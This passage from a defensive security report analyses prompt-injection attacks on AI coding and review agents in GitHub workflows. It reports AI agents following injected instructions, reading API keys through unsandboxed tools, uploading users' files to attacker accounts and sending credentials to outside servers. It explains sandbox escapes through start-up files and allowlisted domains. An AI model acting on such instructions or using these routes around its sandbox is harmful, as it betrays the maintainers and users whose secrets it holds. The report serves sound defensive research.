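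GitHub has moved in the opposite direction with its Copilot reviewer. In July 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* that the reviewer now takes its custom instructions, including AGENTS.md, from the pull request's own branch, which lets a team test new instructions before merging them. The reviewer also reads CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md, according to GitHub's documentation page *Copilot code review*.

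This is a reasonable convenience within a team, because the owner already trusts everyone who can push a branch. If the rule also applies to forks, a stranger can supply instructions for the review of their own code. The experiments did not include Copilot, so they don't show whether it would overlook a flaw as Claude did. This matters more now that a project can count Copilot's approval towards its required number of approvals. Such a project would do well not to count it for changes to instruction files or workflow files.

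### What simulated tests miss

In most earlier benchmarks of agent security, the model proposes a command and the benchmark returns a prepared or invented answer without running anything. These tests take few resources and are repeatable, but they don't show what the command would do on a real machine. To measure the difference, GitInject adapted ten attack tasks for three such benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the results with live runs.

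The unit of comparison is a "channel", a combination of one attack task, one ordinary task and one model. Sixty-nine channels had results from all three simulators (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) and a matching live outcome. In 14 of these, the attack succeeded in the live pipeline. AgentDojo missed 10 of those 14 attacks, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them.

The simulators missed them because a simulated shell has no runner behind it. On a real runner, checkout may have left a token on the disk, another process may hold an API key, and GitHub's command-line tool may already be logged in. A hijacked model that searches the right place finds a working credential. In the simulator, the same command returns nothing or an error, so the benchmark records a failed attack even though the model did everything the attacker asked.

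Simulators can also overstate an attack's success, because they do not reproduce the barriers in a real pipeline. In two of the ten tasks, the model tried to read a token the real sandbox had removed, or to send data over a connection the real network blocked.

Live tests also exposed a false alarm of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed hiding instructions in the error message of a failing test, because one workflow passes such messages to Claude to fix the failure. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, and Claude attached an existing release label to code that nobody had reviewed. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because it checks a field in the event data that GitHub leaves blank for forks. A simulator without that rule would have reported a serious vulnerability that anyone could exploit.

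The miss rates are weak evidence about the simulators in general. The researchers chose six of the ten tasks because they need something that exists only on a live runner, and AgentDojo was never meant to model one. The sample is also small, since AgentDojo's 10 misses out of 14 live successes are compatible with a true miss rate from about 45% to 88%.

An earlier version of *GitInject* reported 80 live successes among 100 combinations. The later version dropped 31 combinations and reports 14 successes. Dropping 31 combinations could remove at most 31 successes, so the researchers must also have measured or counted live outcomes differently. AgentDojo's share of misses stayed at about 71%, but the later version's counts are the better ones to cite.

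### What each defence costs

The researchers also tested defences against nine of the eleven attacks, leaving out the two that arrive through issues. They measured usefulness with five ordinary review tasks: finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests, recognising a false alarm about secrets, verifying a security fix and spotting outdated documentation. They ran every attack and task five times under each set of defences.

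| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Useful tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Checkout stops storing credentials | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Three measures combined | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The same, with outside authors refused | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The nine out of nine in the first row covers a selected set of attacks, each run with the model assigned to it in the earlier tests. Not every model is vulnerable to every attack, since Claude Opus 4.7 refused both instruction-file attacks aimed at it. The score also counts an attack that wastes a dollar the same as one that steals a key. The issue attacks are not included, so a project that adopted all these defences would still have to protect its issue workflows separately, mainly by limiting who can start the agent.

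The setting in the second row, `persist-credentials: false`, offers the best trade-off. By default, checkout leaves the repository token on the runner's disk for later steps, but many review jobs never use it. Turning this off stopped three attacks and left all five tasks working, and the researchers recommend it even for workflows that do not involve a model. A job that pushes commits would need to get its credential another way. The setting does not make the agent less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, and it does not protect the vendor's API key. Google's example workflow already used the setting, so the attackers there targeted the key.

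Restricting what the agent can do or read gives stronger protection. An agent without shell commands cannot carry out the thefts in these tests, even if it has accepted a stranger's instruction file. If the file never reaches the runner, the agent cannot load it. With three measures combined, only two of the nine attacks still worked.

That low count applies only to these nine attacks. The researchers point out that blocking the command they tested does not prove that every other path to a credential is closed. Claude Code's lists of safe commands had gaps that nobody noticed until Meged looked for them. An attacker can also mislead a reviewer through the pull request description without using a shell or an instruction file. The attack that runs up the owner's bill is also hard to prevent with these controls, and the researchers suggest limiting the length of the text passed to the model.

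The loss of one task in five could also be misleading, because an agent that only comments on code may barely need the shell, while one that has to build the project and run its tests cannot work without it. Removing every Markdown file would also hide legitimate documentation changes.

The last row reaches zero because the agent never sees an outsider's pull request. *GitInject* describes this as refusing service rather than making the reviewer more robust. A company team that gets few outside contributions may lose almost nothing. But an open-source project that installed the agent to help with strangers' pull requests gets no automated review of them, even though three of the five tasks remain. The filter also doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a trusted contributor's account.

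GitHub can require a maintainer to approve each workflow run from an outside contributor, which is a compromise between these positions. The researchers give this option no score because approval doesn't make the agent any harder to mislead. But it does give the maintainer a chance to notice a change to CLAUDE.md, which is far easier to spot than a subtle flaw in a security module.

### Which projects the results apply to

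The Gemini results depend on a change the researchers made to the workflow. They replaced the `pull_request` trigger in Google's example with the privileged `pull_request_target`, an option Google documents with a security warning. Without the change, a job triggered from a fork would not have had the key the attack was meant to steal.

That raises a question about the Claude and Codex results, because those workflows kept the ordinary trigger. The key for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models is normally a secret too, and GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* confirms that forks do not get secrets under the ordinary trigger, so a stranger's fork should not be able to start a working review in a standard public repository. The results apply more directly to projects that pass their secrets to such jobs, as some do, and to attackers who can push a branch to the repository itself. The finding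 about instruction files still holds, since the harness loads them the same way no matter who proposed them, but fewer projects are exposed to complete strangers than the phrase "default configuration" suggests.

GitHub has since made the Gemini arrangement harder to set up by accident. It set December 2 as the date for blocking the `pull_request_target` trigger in public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). The arrangement also requires the workflow to fetch the stranger's files, which the newest version of checkout has refused to do by default since June. GitHub (2026) scheduled the same change for older supported versions in July, though workflows tied to an exact version do not receive it automatically. A project can still deliberately switch off both protections or fetch the files by other means.

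The tests used models and workflows as they existed at the time, and the researchers expect some results to change as vendors respond. They released the attacks with the test system, so others can rerun them on newer versions.

Five runs is also a small sample. An attack that fails all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, using the 95% interval that the researchers apply elsewhere. The evidence that an instruction's placement matters is stronger. If placement made no difference, five successes in ten runs would all come from the same placement only about 1 time in 126, and the same complete split appeared with several models.

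The small number of runs matters most for the models that appeared to resist, because an attack that works one time in twenty would still fail five runs in a row more than three-quarters of the time.

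## How far models that resist injected instructions help

If models keep getting better at ignoring injected instructions, the problem might eventually go away without any change to workflows or permissions. *GitInject* partly supports this. Most of the nine models it tested did not follow instructions in pull request and issue text. The exceptions were GPT-4o-mini, which failed against both attacks that applied to it, and two of Google's smaller Gemini models, which each failed against one of four. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted instruction files, and each was its vendor's newest model in the test. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's newest, followed both files.

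The test was small, with only two instruction-file attacks per vendor, and the outcome depended on more than the model. When the researchers ran Claude Code on Hugging Face, an instruction in a pull request description to steal a token worked in all five runs. The same text had failed every time on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect, but did not confirm, that the Hugging Face agent does not separate the project's instructions from the pull request description.

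A model that resists injected instructions may also sometimes ignore a genuine rule in an instruction file, because it cannot tell who wrote the file and has to judge from the content whether the owner would have wanted it. *GitInject*'s ordinary review tasks did not include such a rule, so they don't show how often this happens.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. The AI security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with British and American government institutes and several model developers, offering $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

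In each of the 41 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary task and the participant wrote part of something the agent would read. The 15 coding scenarios used copies of real open-source repositories and pull request reviews, with the participant's text in places such as a comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. Attacks succeeded 2.51% of the time against coding agents, 3.13% against agents operating a graphical interface and 4.82% against agents with other tools. The researchers suggest that the coding rate was lowest because those scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training material.

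Participants had advantages that a stranger on GitHub usually lacks. They saw the whole conversation leading up to their text, knew which action they needed the agent to take, and could revise the text after watching the agent respond. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

In another respect the rates are too low for a build pipeline, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, whether or not it hid this, which is roughly twice its official rate. The most resistant models did so in 1% to 3%. An attacker who has stolen a publishing token can use it even if the agent reports the theft, so the higher figures are more relevant to a workflow that nobody is watching.

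A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Models that scored better on a benchmark of difficult science questions were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, though the two had similar benchmark scores. Whether the vendor has trained a model to resist these attacks seems to matter more.

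Some developers have evidently made their models more resistant to injected instructions. The researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against every model in the competition, as well as Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been included. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model because some of the attacks had been written against the older one, but these were too few to account for the gap.

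According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition with newer models up to August 2026 and has organised a three-week bug bounty against production agent harnesses. The bounty should be more informative about deployed tools because it tests the model together with the software around it.

### What the vendors report

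Vendors publish their own injection tests in system cards, which describe how they evaluated a model before release. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker could adapt and had 200 attempts per scenario.

The apparent rapid progress is less consistent across models and tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. On coding and computer-use safety tests, however, it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Opus 4.8's percentages look worse than those of the older Opus 4.6, but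 a harder test is at least as likely an explanation as a less resistant model.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports an October robustness score for OpenAI's model that leaves a failure rate of 2.87%. That is seven times the figure for Fable 5, but it doesn't mean GPT-6 Sol is seven times easier to attack, because a test that replays a fixed collection of attacks measures something different from one in which the attacker learns from each refusal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that adaptive attacks can get past published defences against prompt injection, and Dziemian and colleagues note that some of these defences had reported attack success rates of zero. Both figures are also for older models, since Anthropic has now released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2.

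How an attack success rate is counted matters as much as the attacker it was measured against. A rate of 0.41% could be the share of individual attempts that succeed, in which case a persistent attacker might well get through. It could also be the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeds, which would mean the model hardly ever fails, even against a persistent attacker.

### From one attempt to many

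Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If the success rate is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
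| 1% | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 18% |

At a success rate of 0.41% per attempt, an attacker would have a 56% chance of at least one breach in 200 attempts. To keep the chance below 1% over 100 attempts, a model could follow the injected instructions in no more than about one attempt in 10,000.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, without added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate would pass 78% after about eight attempts. It actually reached 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with the safeguards on.

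The likely reason is that targets differ. An average success rate of 1% can mean that one attempt in a hundred succeeds against every target, or that attempts often succeed against a few targets and almost never against the rest. In the second case, more attempts on a resistant target achieve little, so the formula overstates the danger to a project whose agent is resistant. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 of the competition's scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants should have broken about 30 of the scenarios. They broke 13, though an uneven spread of attempts may explain part of the shortfall.

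Repeating the same text also helps an attacker less than the formula implies. *GitInject* got the same outcome in all five runs of each attack on GitHub, so an attacker who reposts a failed message will probably fail again.

An attacker who has found a text that works has much better odds than one in two hundred. Participants could change their text after seeing a refusal until they found one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

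An injection that works on one model can also work on others and in other scenarios. The attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One participant's template, with only small wording changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks developed against weak models rarely worked on strong ones, so the difficult part is finding the first attack that works on a strong model, which other people can then reuse.

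The attacker may not need to test injections in public either. A public workflow file shows which agent a project uses, what its prompt contains and which tools it has. Anyone can rebuild that workflow in a private repository and pay for the model's time, as Aikido did with Google's issue-sorting workflow to report the flaw. The maintainer might then see only one suspicious issue, containing text that had already worked many times elsewhere. Limiting how often a stranger can trigger the project's agent is still sensible, but it would not restrict these private tests.

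### Whether a low rate is low enough

One view is that falling success rates will make these attacks not worth the effort. Criminals have other ways to steal credentials, many of them more reliable. Each attempt on a real repository takes work, may lose the attacker an account, and leaves text that a maintainer or researcher can find. If injections succeed once in 250 attempts instead of once in 50, attackers need five times as many attempts for the same result, and some will turn to easier targets. Nakibly and Babo found few hidden prompt injections when they searched GitHub, which is consistent with this view, although attackers may just not have taken up the method yet.

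However, these attacks are not very expensive. The competition paid less than $5 in prize money per successful attack. This is only a rough guide, because participants also competed for reputation and ran no legal risk, and attacks on the most resistant models took many more attempts. But a token that can publish a widely used package is worth far more than $5 to a thief.

An attacker who doesn't care which project they compromise can also spread attempts across many projects. *GitInject* reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's action, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. Many of these workflows will not run when a stranger triggers them. If 1,000 did, an attacker who tried each one once with a 0.5% success rate could expect to compromise five. The targets would be different projects, so one vigilant maintainer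 would do little to protect the others. The campaign of 1 September also spread its posts across projects, though it did not depend on a model.

The opposing view is that a security boundary has to hold against someone who keeps trying and chooses the weakest point. A model that resists 99.5% of attempts cannot be relied on to do that, which is why the NCSC wants safeguards outside it. Dziemian and colleagues, drawing on their own data, also call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from directing its actions. They add that even a low attack success rate matters because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but nearly all of those inputs are harmless and the rate applies only to attacks.

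The economic argument works best for predicting how many projects will suffer an attack. It is a poor basis for deciding which credentials one project should give its agent, because a maintainer cannot know whether a determined attacker will pick that project. A failure rate of 0.5% is acceptable if the worst a hijacked agent can do is apply the wrong label, but not if the job holds a token that can publish to millions of users. For such a job, even the best figures above are too weak to replace limits on the agent's access.

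### Attacks that do not have to persuade the model

Resistance to injected instructions helps only if the attack depends on the model following them. The commands in the September campaign and the pull request title that exposed Nx's publishing token both targeted a shell rather than the model. In Tenable's attack on Anthropic's action and Novee's on Gemini CLI, the harness started a program named in a stranger's configuration file, regardless of how the model would have responded to it. A very long pull request description can run up the owner's bill even if the model refuses to follow the instructions in it.

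In other cases the model makes the harmful choice, but there is no injected instruction for it to refuse. It may invent a package name that an attacker has registered, or follow what look like normal set-up notes, as Claude Code did in 0DIN's demonstration.

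## Sandboxes around coding agents: what they contain and what they miss

A sandbox can limit the harm in such cases because its rules apply to a program no matter why it started. Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which only such limits would have helped. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt's routine set-up steps included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. As with the Nx prompt, the instruction arrived as the user's own request.

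The post also reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic considers this a strong result but concludes that defences in the model are not enough on their own.

### What a sandbox enforces

A program must request access from the operating system to open a file or a network connection, and the operating system can refuse. A sandbox is a set of rules that determines which requests are refused for a process and every process it starts. Unlike a command checker, the operating system responds to what the program actually attempts. If an approved command turns out to start another program, as in Meged's attack on Anthropic's action, the second program runs under the same limits.

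File rules usually treat reading and writing separately, so an agent may be able to read a library but not change it. Other rules hide the machine's other processes, whose memory and settings may contain credentials that the agent doesn't have. Network rules determine which addresses a program can reach. The person who sets up the environment separately decides which credentials to put in it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code that an agent writes can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment provides.

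### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* announced features for Claude Code built on a sandbox. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the sandbox is off by default. Once a developer turns it on, it covers the shell commands that Claude runs and the processes they start. These can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. Unless the developer restricts reading too, they can read almost every file on the computer, including files that hold credentials.

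Sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each site against a list of allowed sites. The list starts empty, and in the ordinary mode Claude Code asks the developer when a command needs a new site.

The sandbox also stops commands from editing some files inside the project folder, including Claude Code's settings, shell start-up files and the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. A command that edited them could give itself more permissions or get code to run outside the sandbox later. The only way for a developer to allow edits to one of these files is to turn off all the file limits.

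Docker, which runs programs in containers (isolated environments that share the machine's operating system), is incompatible with the sandbox, and most database clients can't connect from inside it. When a command fails, Claude may propose running it again outside the sandbox, which requires the developer's approval in the ordinary mode. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Administrators can forbid both behaviors. If they forbid retries outside the sandbox, Claude Code also ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox, which matters because a stranger may have written them.

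Codex has stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that is on from the start, with no network access and write access only to the active workspace. Within the workspace, Git's data and Codex's settings folder remain read-only. Codex asks before editing files outside the workspace or running a command that needs the network. If a developer turns on network access, commands can reach any site unless the developer also turns on a separate filter. For its own staff's use of Codex, OpenAI has a policy that permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

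The cloud version of Codex runs in two phases, in containers that OpenAI manages. During set-up, it can use the network to install the project's dependencies and has access to any secrets configured for the project. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent works offline by default.

Codex's defaults protect users without any setup, while Claude Code users have to turn its sandbox on. A strict default also causes more commands to fail, and each failure gives the developer a reason to loosen the restrictions.

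### Why file and network limits depend on each other

An agent that can write only in the project folder but has an open network connection can send out anything it can read if an injected instruction takes control of it. In Claude Code, this could by default include the developer's login keys. Stricter rules on reading would protect the keys but not a private project's source code, which the agent needs to read to do its job.

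If a sandbox blocks network access but lets the agent write anywhere, the agent can edit a file that the developer's terminal runs automatically the next time it opens. The agent's code then runs outside the sandbox, with network access. NVIDIA gives start-up files as an example of this risk and recommends blocking both writes outside the workspace and unapproved network connections.

A list of permitted sites can also allow too much. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The virtual machine needed access to Anthropic's own service. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account there, and the proxy allowed the traffic because its destination was on the list. Anthropic now accepts only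 requests that carry the session's own credential.

Anthropic concludes that allowing access to a site means allowing everything someone can do through it. The firewall around GitHub's Copilot agent had the same weakness. In Cowork, the virtual machine worked correctly, but the proxy, which Anthropic had built itself, failed.

### Fewer permission prompts

If a command can do little damage inside a sandbox, the harness can run it without asking the user. Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

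Fewer permission prompts may make people safer. Anthropic's usage data show that users approved about 93% of prompts, and the company says that people pay less attention to each one as they see more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that attention drops, since most commands an agent proposes are harmless and deserve approval. But someone who approves nearly every prompt can easily approve a harmful one.

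Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. Anthropic thinks they had stopped checking individual steps and were watching for signs that the agent had gone off course. This could catch a long task that gradually goes wrong, but it is unlikely to stop a command that sends out a key in a second.

### A sandbox that covered only the shell

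In an unattended workflow, the isolation has to work without approval prompts. In April 2026 Microsoft found a gap in the isolation around Anthropic's GitHub action. When a project let people without write access start the action, the harness ran shell commands in a Linux sandbox and removed credentials from their environment. But Claude's file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox, in the main process, which held the workflow's Anthropic key. The tool had full access to that process's environment variables.

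Microsoft tested the action with the shell protection switched on. Text that a stranger could have put in an issue led Claude to read the key with the file-reading tool. The key then appeared in the output in disguised form, despite Claude's safety training and GitHub's secret scanner. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic mitigated it by 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128, which stops the tool from reading some sensitive system files.

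The protection around the shell had worked, but the agent could also reach the machine in other ways. An injected instruction can direct a model to use any of its tools, so hiding a secret from one tool doesn't protect it if another can read it. The protection also has to be in place before anything untrusted runs, and in Gemini CLI's CVE-2026-12537 it was not.

This kind of gap can be hard to find by testing. Microsoft's researchers first gave an AI model access to the runner without the source code, and an hour of automated analysis found nothing useful. They found the flaw after they gave the model the code and directed its work. A maintainer who checked the action by running a few shell commands would probably have seen a clean environment and concluded that the key was safe.

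Anthropic's fix depends on its list of forbidden files being complete. Microsoft points out that the key would not have been in the environment if the file-reading tool had run in the same sandbox as the shell. According to Anthropic's documentation, the file tools still run outside the sandbox. The file-reading and web-fetching tools follow separate permission rules, so hiding a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool, and the list of permitted sites doesn't restrict the web-fetching tool. Some helper programs that Claude Code starts, such as local MCP servers, have the user's full access.

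Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary. The company ran into problems with this approach in Cowork. At first the agent ran inside the virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent out, so that only the code it executes runs in the virtual machine. Business customers also found that their security software couldn't inspect what happened in the virtual machine.

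Running the whole agent in a container protects the rest of the computer, but not keys stored in the container. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including Codex's credentials.

### The issue labeller in the Codex repository

OpenAI used Codex in its own repository to suggest labels for new issues. A scanner from Depi, the security company where Worty and Madder work, flagged this workflow as open to prompt injection. Some of Depi's customers thought the warning was a false positive because they couldn't believe Codex would be vulnerable.

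Any GitHub user could start the workflow, which put each issue's title and text into the prompt, according to *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab. Cline's triage bot had combined the same two mistakes. In Depi's tests, the isolation around Codex did not keep the agent away from credentials elsewhere on the runner. The researchers then described a path through the shared build cache to the release of Codex's npm package, which developers download millions of times a month.

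Worty and Madder say the flaw let them take control of the real package's publishing pipeline. Antipov is more cautious, reporting that Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment, with a more permissive sandbox setting than OpenAI's workflow had. Nobody has fully shown that the whole chain would have worked against OpenAI's original configuration. In June 2026, GitHub had also restricted what untrusted events could write to the cache, so whether that step worked would have depended on the workflow's exact permissions. The work is good evidence that the labeller was unsafe, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have published a release. Antipov found no confirmation that anyone had published an infected version.

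Depi reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports for companies. OpenAI corrected the configuration and replaced the agent in the workflow with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands. It paid Depi an initial reward of $1,000, and the final amount was still under review in mid-November.

Removing the tools from an agent that labels issues is better than strengthening its sandbox, because the model only has to read the issue and choose a label. An agent that has to build and test a project would still need a sandbox.

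### Files that trusted programs run later

Even if a sandbox has no flaws, the files an agent writes remain after it has finished. Editors, version-control programs and build tools read files in the project folder and may run programs that those files specify, usually outside the sandbox and with the developer's full privileges. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, found cases across Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity in which a trusted program outside the sandbox acted on something the agent had written inside it.

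Claude Code and Codex protect certain files, but this is a partial defence because, as with VS Code's list of sensitive files, the vendor may have missed some that need protection. A developer may also install an extension that automatically runs something from a file not on the list.

A list of protected files also can't include the source code, because the agent has to be able to change it. If an injected instruction leads the agent to add harmful code, as in the AIShellJack experiments, a sandbox would contain that code while the agent tested it, but not when the developer later ran the program in an ordinary terminal. The developer would have to review the change first or run the program in a sandbox too.

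In a workflow, the next step of the same job may use the agent's files. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* therefore recommends making Codex the job's last step, so that no later step inherits unexpected changes. In its example, Codex reviews a pull request in one job, and a second job posts the review from a separate machine. The second job receives only the text of Codex's final message.

The separation in the example is incomplete, because the first job's token also has permission to write to pull requests, although only the second job posts anything. A maintainer who copies the example could remove that permission from the first job.

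### Removing a secret or never supplying it

A harness typically removes a secret by deleting its environment variable before starting a command. Because the secret was already on the machine, other processes may still have copies, as they did with Gemini CLI, Copilot and Anthropic's action.

Someone also has to know which credentials to remove. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so it protects only the files and variables that a developer or administrator specifies. Codex's cloud version makes this easier by removing credentials before the agent starts. But if a set-up script has saved a credential to a file, that copy may remain.

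If a secret never enters the agent's environment, an attacker cannot find a copy of it there. Anthropic redesigned one of its agent systems for this reason. Code that Claude wrote had been running in the same container as the system's credentials, so an injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Giving the tokens fewer permissions would have meant assuming what Claude could not do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Anthropic's "structural fix" was to keep the tokens where the sandbox could not reach them.

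An agent can use a service without holding its credential. Anthropic describes a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds an API key to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees the key. OpenAI's GitHub action also uses a proxy for the OpenAI key, but this proxy runs on the same runner as Codex. To protect secrets in the runner's memory, the action by default removes administrator rights for the rest of the job before Codex starts. OpenAI warns against relying on Codex's read-only mode alone to protect secrets, because Codex still runs with elevated privileges in that mode.

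Claude Code's sandbox can "mask" a credential by giving commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved sites. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, a feature that Anthropic still calls experimental. A mistake in the settings can undo the protection. On Linux, a developer can specify a pattern that finds the secret within a file, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable.

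Keeping the credential out of reach doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing it through the proxy. With a model key, the agent could run up a bill until the job ended. That is better than having the key stolen, since a thief could use it from anywhere until somebody revoked it. But if the proxy held a publishing token and passed on every request, the agent could publish a malicious release without ever seeing the token. To prevent this, the proxy would have to restrict what the agent can request, or the job should have no access to publishing.

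Often the job doesn't need the credential, and a setting such as `persist-credentials: false` can keep it off the runner's disk. For keys a workflow does need, Microsoft advises granting minimum permissions, using a separate key for each workflow and environment, and monitoring for unusual activity. With separate keys, the maintainer can tell which workflow a leaked key came from and revoke it without stopping the others.

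## GitHub Agentic Workflows: keeping the agent away from write access

An agent without write credentials can still be useful if it can request changes and other software decides whether to make them. GitHub Agentic Workflows is built on this idea. A maintainer describes a task, such as labelling issues or investigating a failed build, in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow that runs Claude, Codex or Copilot. GitHub opened the product for public preview in June (GitHub, 2026). *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) dates the full release, on free and paid plans, to 28 October.

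GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will abuse the channels it is supposed to use. This is close to the NCSC's advice. To keep write credentials out of the agent's reach, GitHub divides the run into several jobs and gives write permission only to those that start after the agent has finished.

### What the agent can read

The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub. It reads issues and code through a gateway in a separate container, which holds the credentials for that access. For agents that support it, a proxy in another container holds the key for the model. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that other code running beside the agent could still send requests through this proxy. The proxies that Anthropic and OpenAI use have the same limit.

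A firewall sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy that permits only listed domains. The list can include whole groups of sites, such as those that serve Python packages, because the agent may need them to build a project.

GitHub also cleans the text of an issue before the agent reads it, removing terminal control codes, replacing links to unapproved sites and shortening very long text. It converts HTML tags and comments into plain text in parentheses, so they no longer work as HTML, but the model can still read the words inside a hidden comment. GitHub's diagram labels the result "Safe for AI consumption". That label is too strong because an injection in ordinary English passes through unchanged.

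*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a second filter, which selects material by author instead of wording. On a public repository, the gateway by default shows the agent only material from the repository's owners, members and collaborators. A trusted reviewer can let in an item by adding an approval label. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, workflows that start on pull requests also ignore forks unless the maintainer allows them.

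The author filter protects much better than the cleaning, but a maintainer who wants a triage bot to sort strangers' issues has to relax the filter or approve each issue first. Cline's maintainers faced the same choice when they decided who could start their bot.

### How a label reaches an issue

Suppose a project wants its agent to label new issues "bug", "documentation" or "performance". In the workflow file, the maintainer permits only one kind of change, adding labels, and only those three labels. The maintainer also lets strangers' issues through the filter. A visitor then reports that the login page is slow.

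The first job checks whether this visitor may start the workflow, and the second cleans the text. In the third, the agent reads the issue and calls a tool to add the label "performance". The tool checks that the request has the right fields and value types, then writes it as one line in a file without contacting GitHub. The agent gets back an identifier, which confirms only that the tool has recorded the request.

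When the agent finishes, a clean-up step searches the run's files for the exact values of known secrets and masks them. The job then uploads the file of requests, and a separate threat-detection job examines it. If that job finds nothing suspicious, a final job starts with permission to write to issues.

The final job runs ordinary code that checks how many requests the agent made, whether "performance" is on the maintainer's list and whether the label exists in the repository. By default, the job can change only the issue that started the run, so the agent cannot redirect the request to another issue. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires all these checks to come before any call to GitHub, so that an invalid request has no effect. If the checks pass, the job adds the label.

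If the visitor had hidden an injection in the report, the agent might have requested "documentation" instead, and the final job would have accepted it. That is about the worst a hijacked agent could do to the project through this route. The separation is also cleaner than in the two-stage Codex workflow, because the final job receives a file of requests rather than the folder the agent worked in.

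Even adding a label can be risky, because some projects use labels to start other workflows. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* therefore lets a maintainer block label names that match certain patterns. The final job applies the block even when the list of permitted labels allows the name.

### Limits that depend on the maintainer

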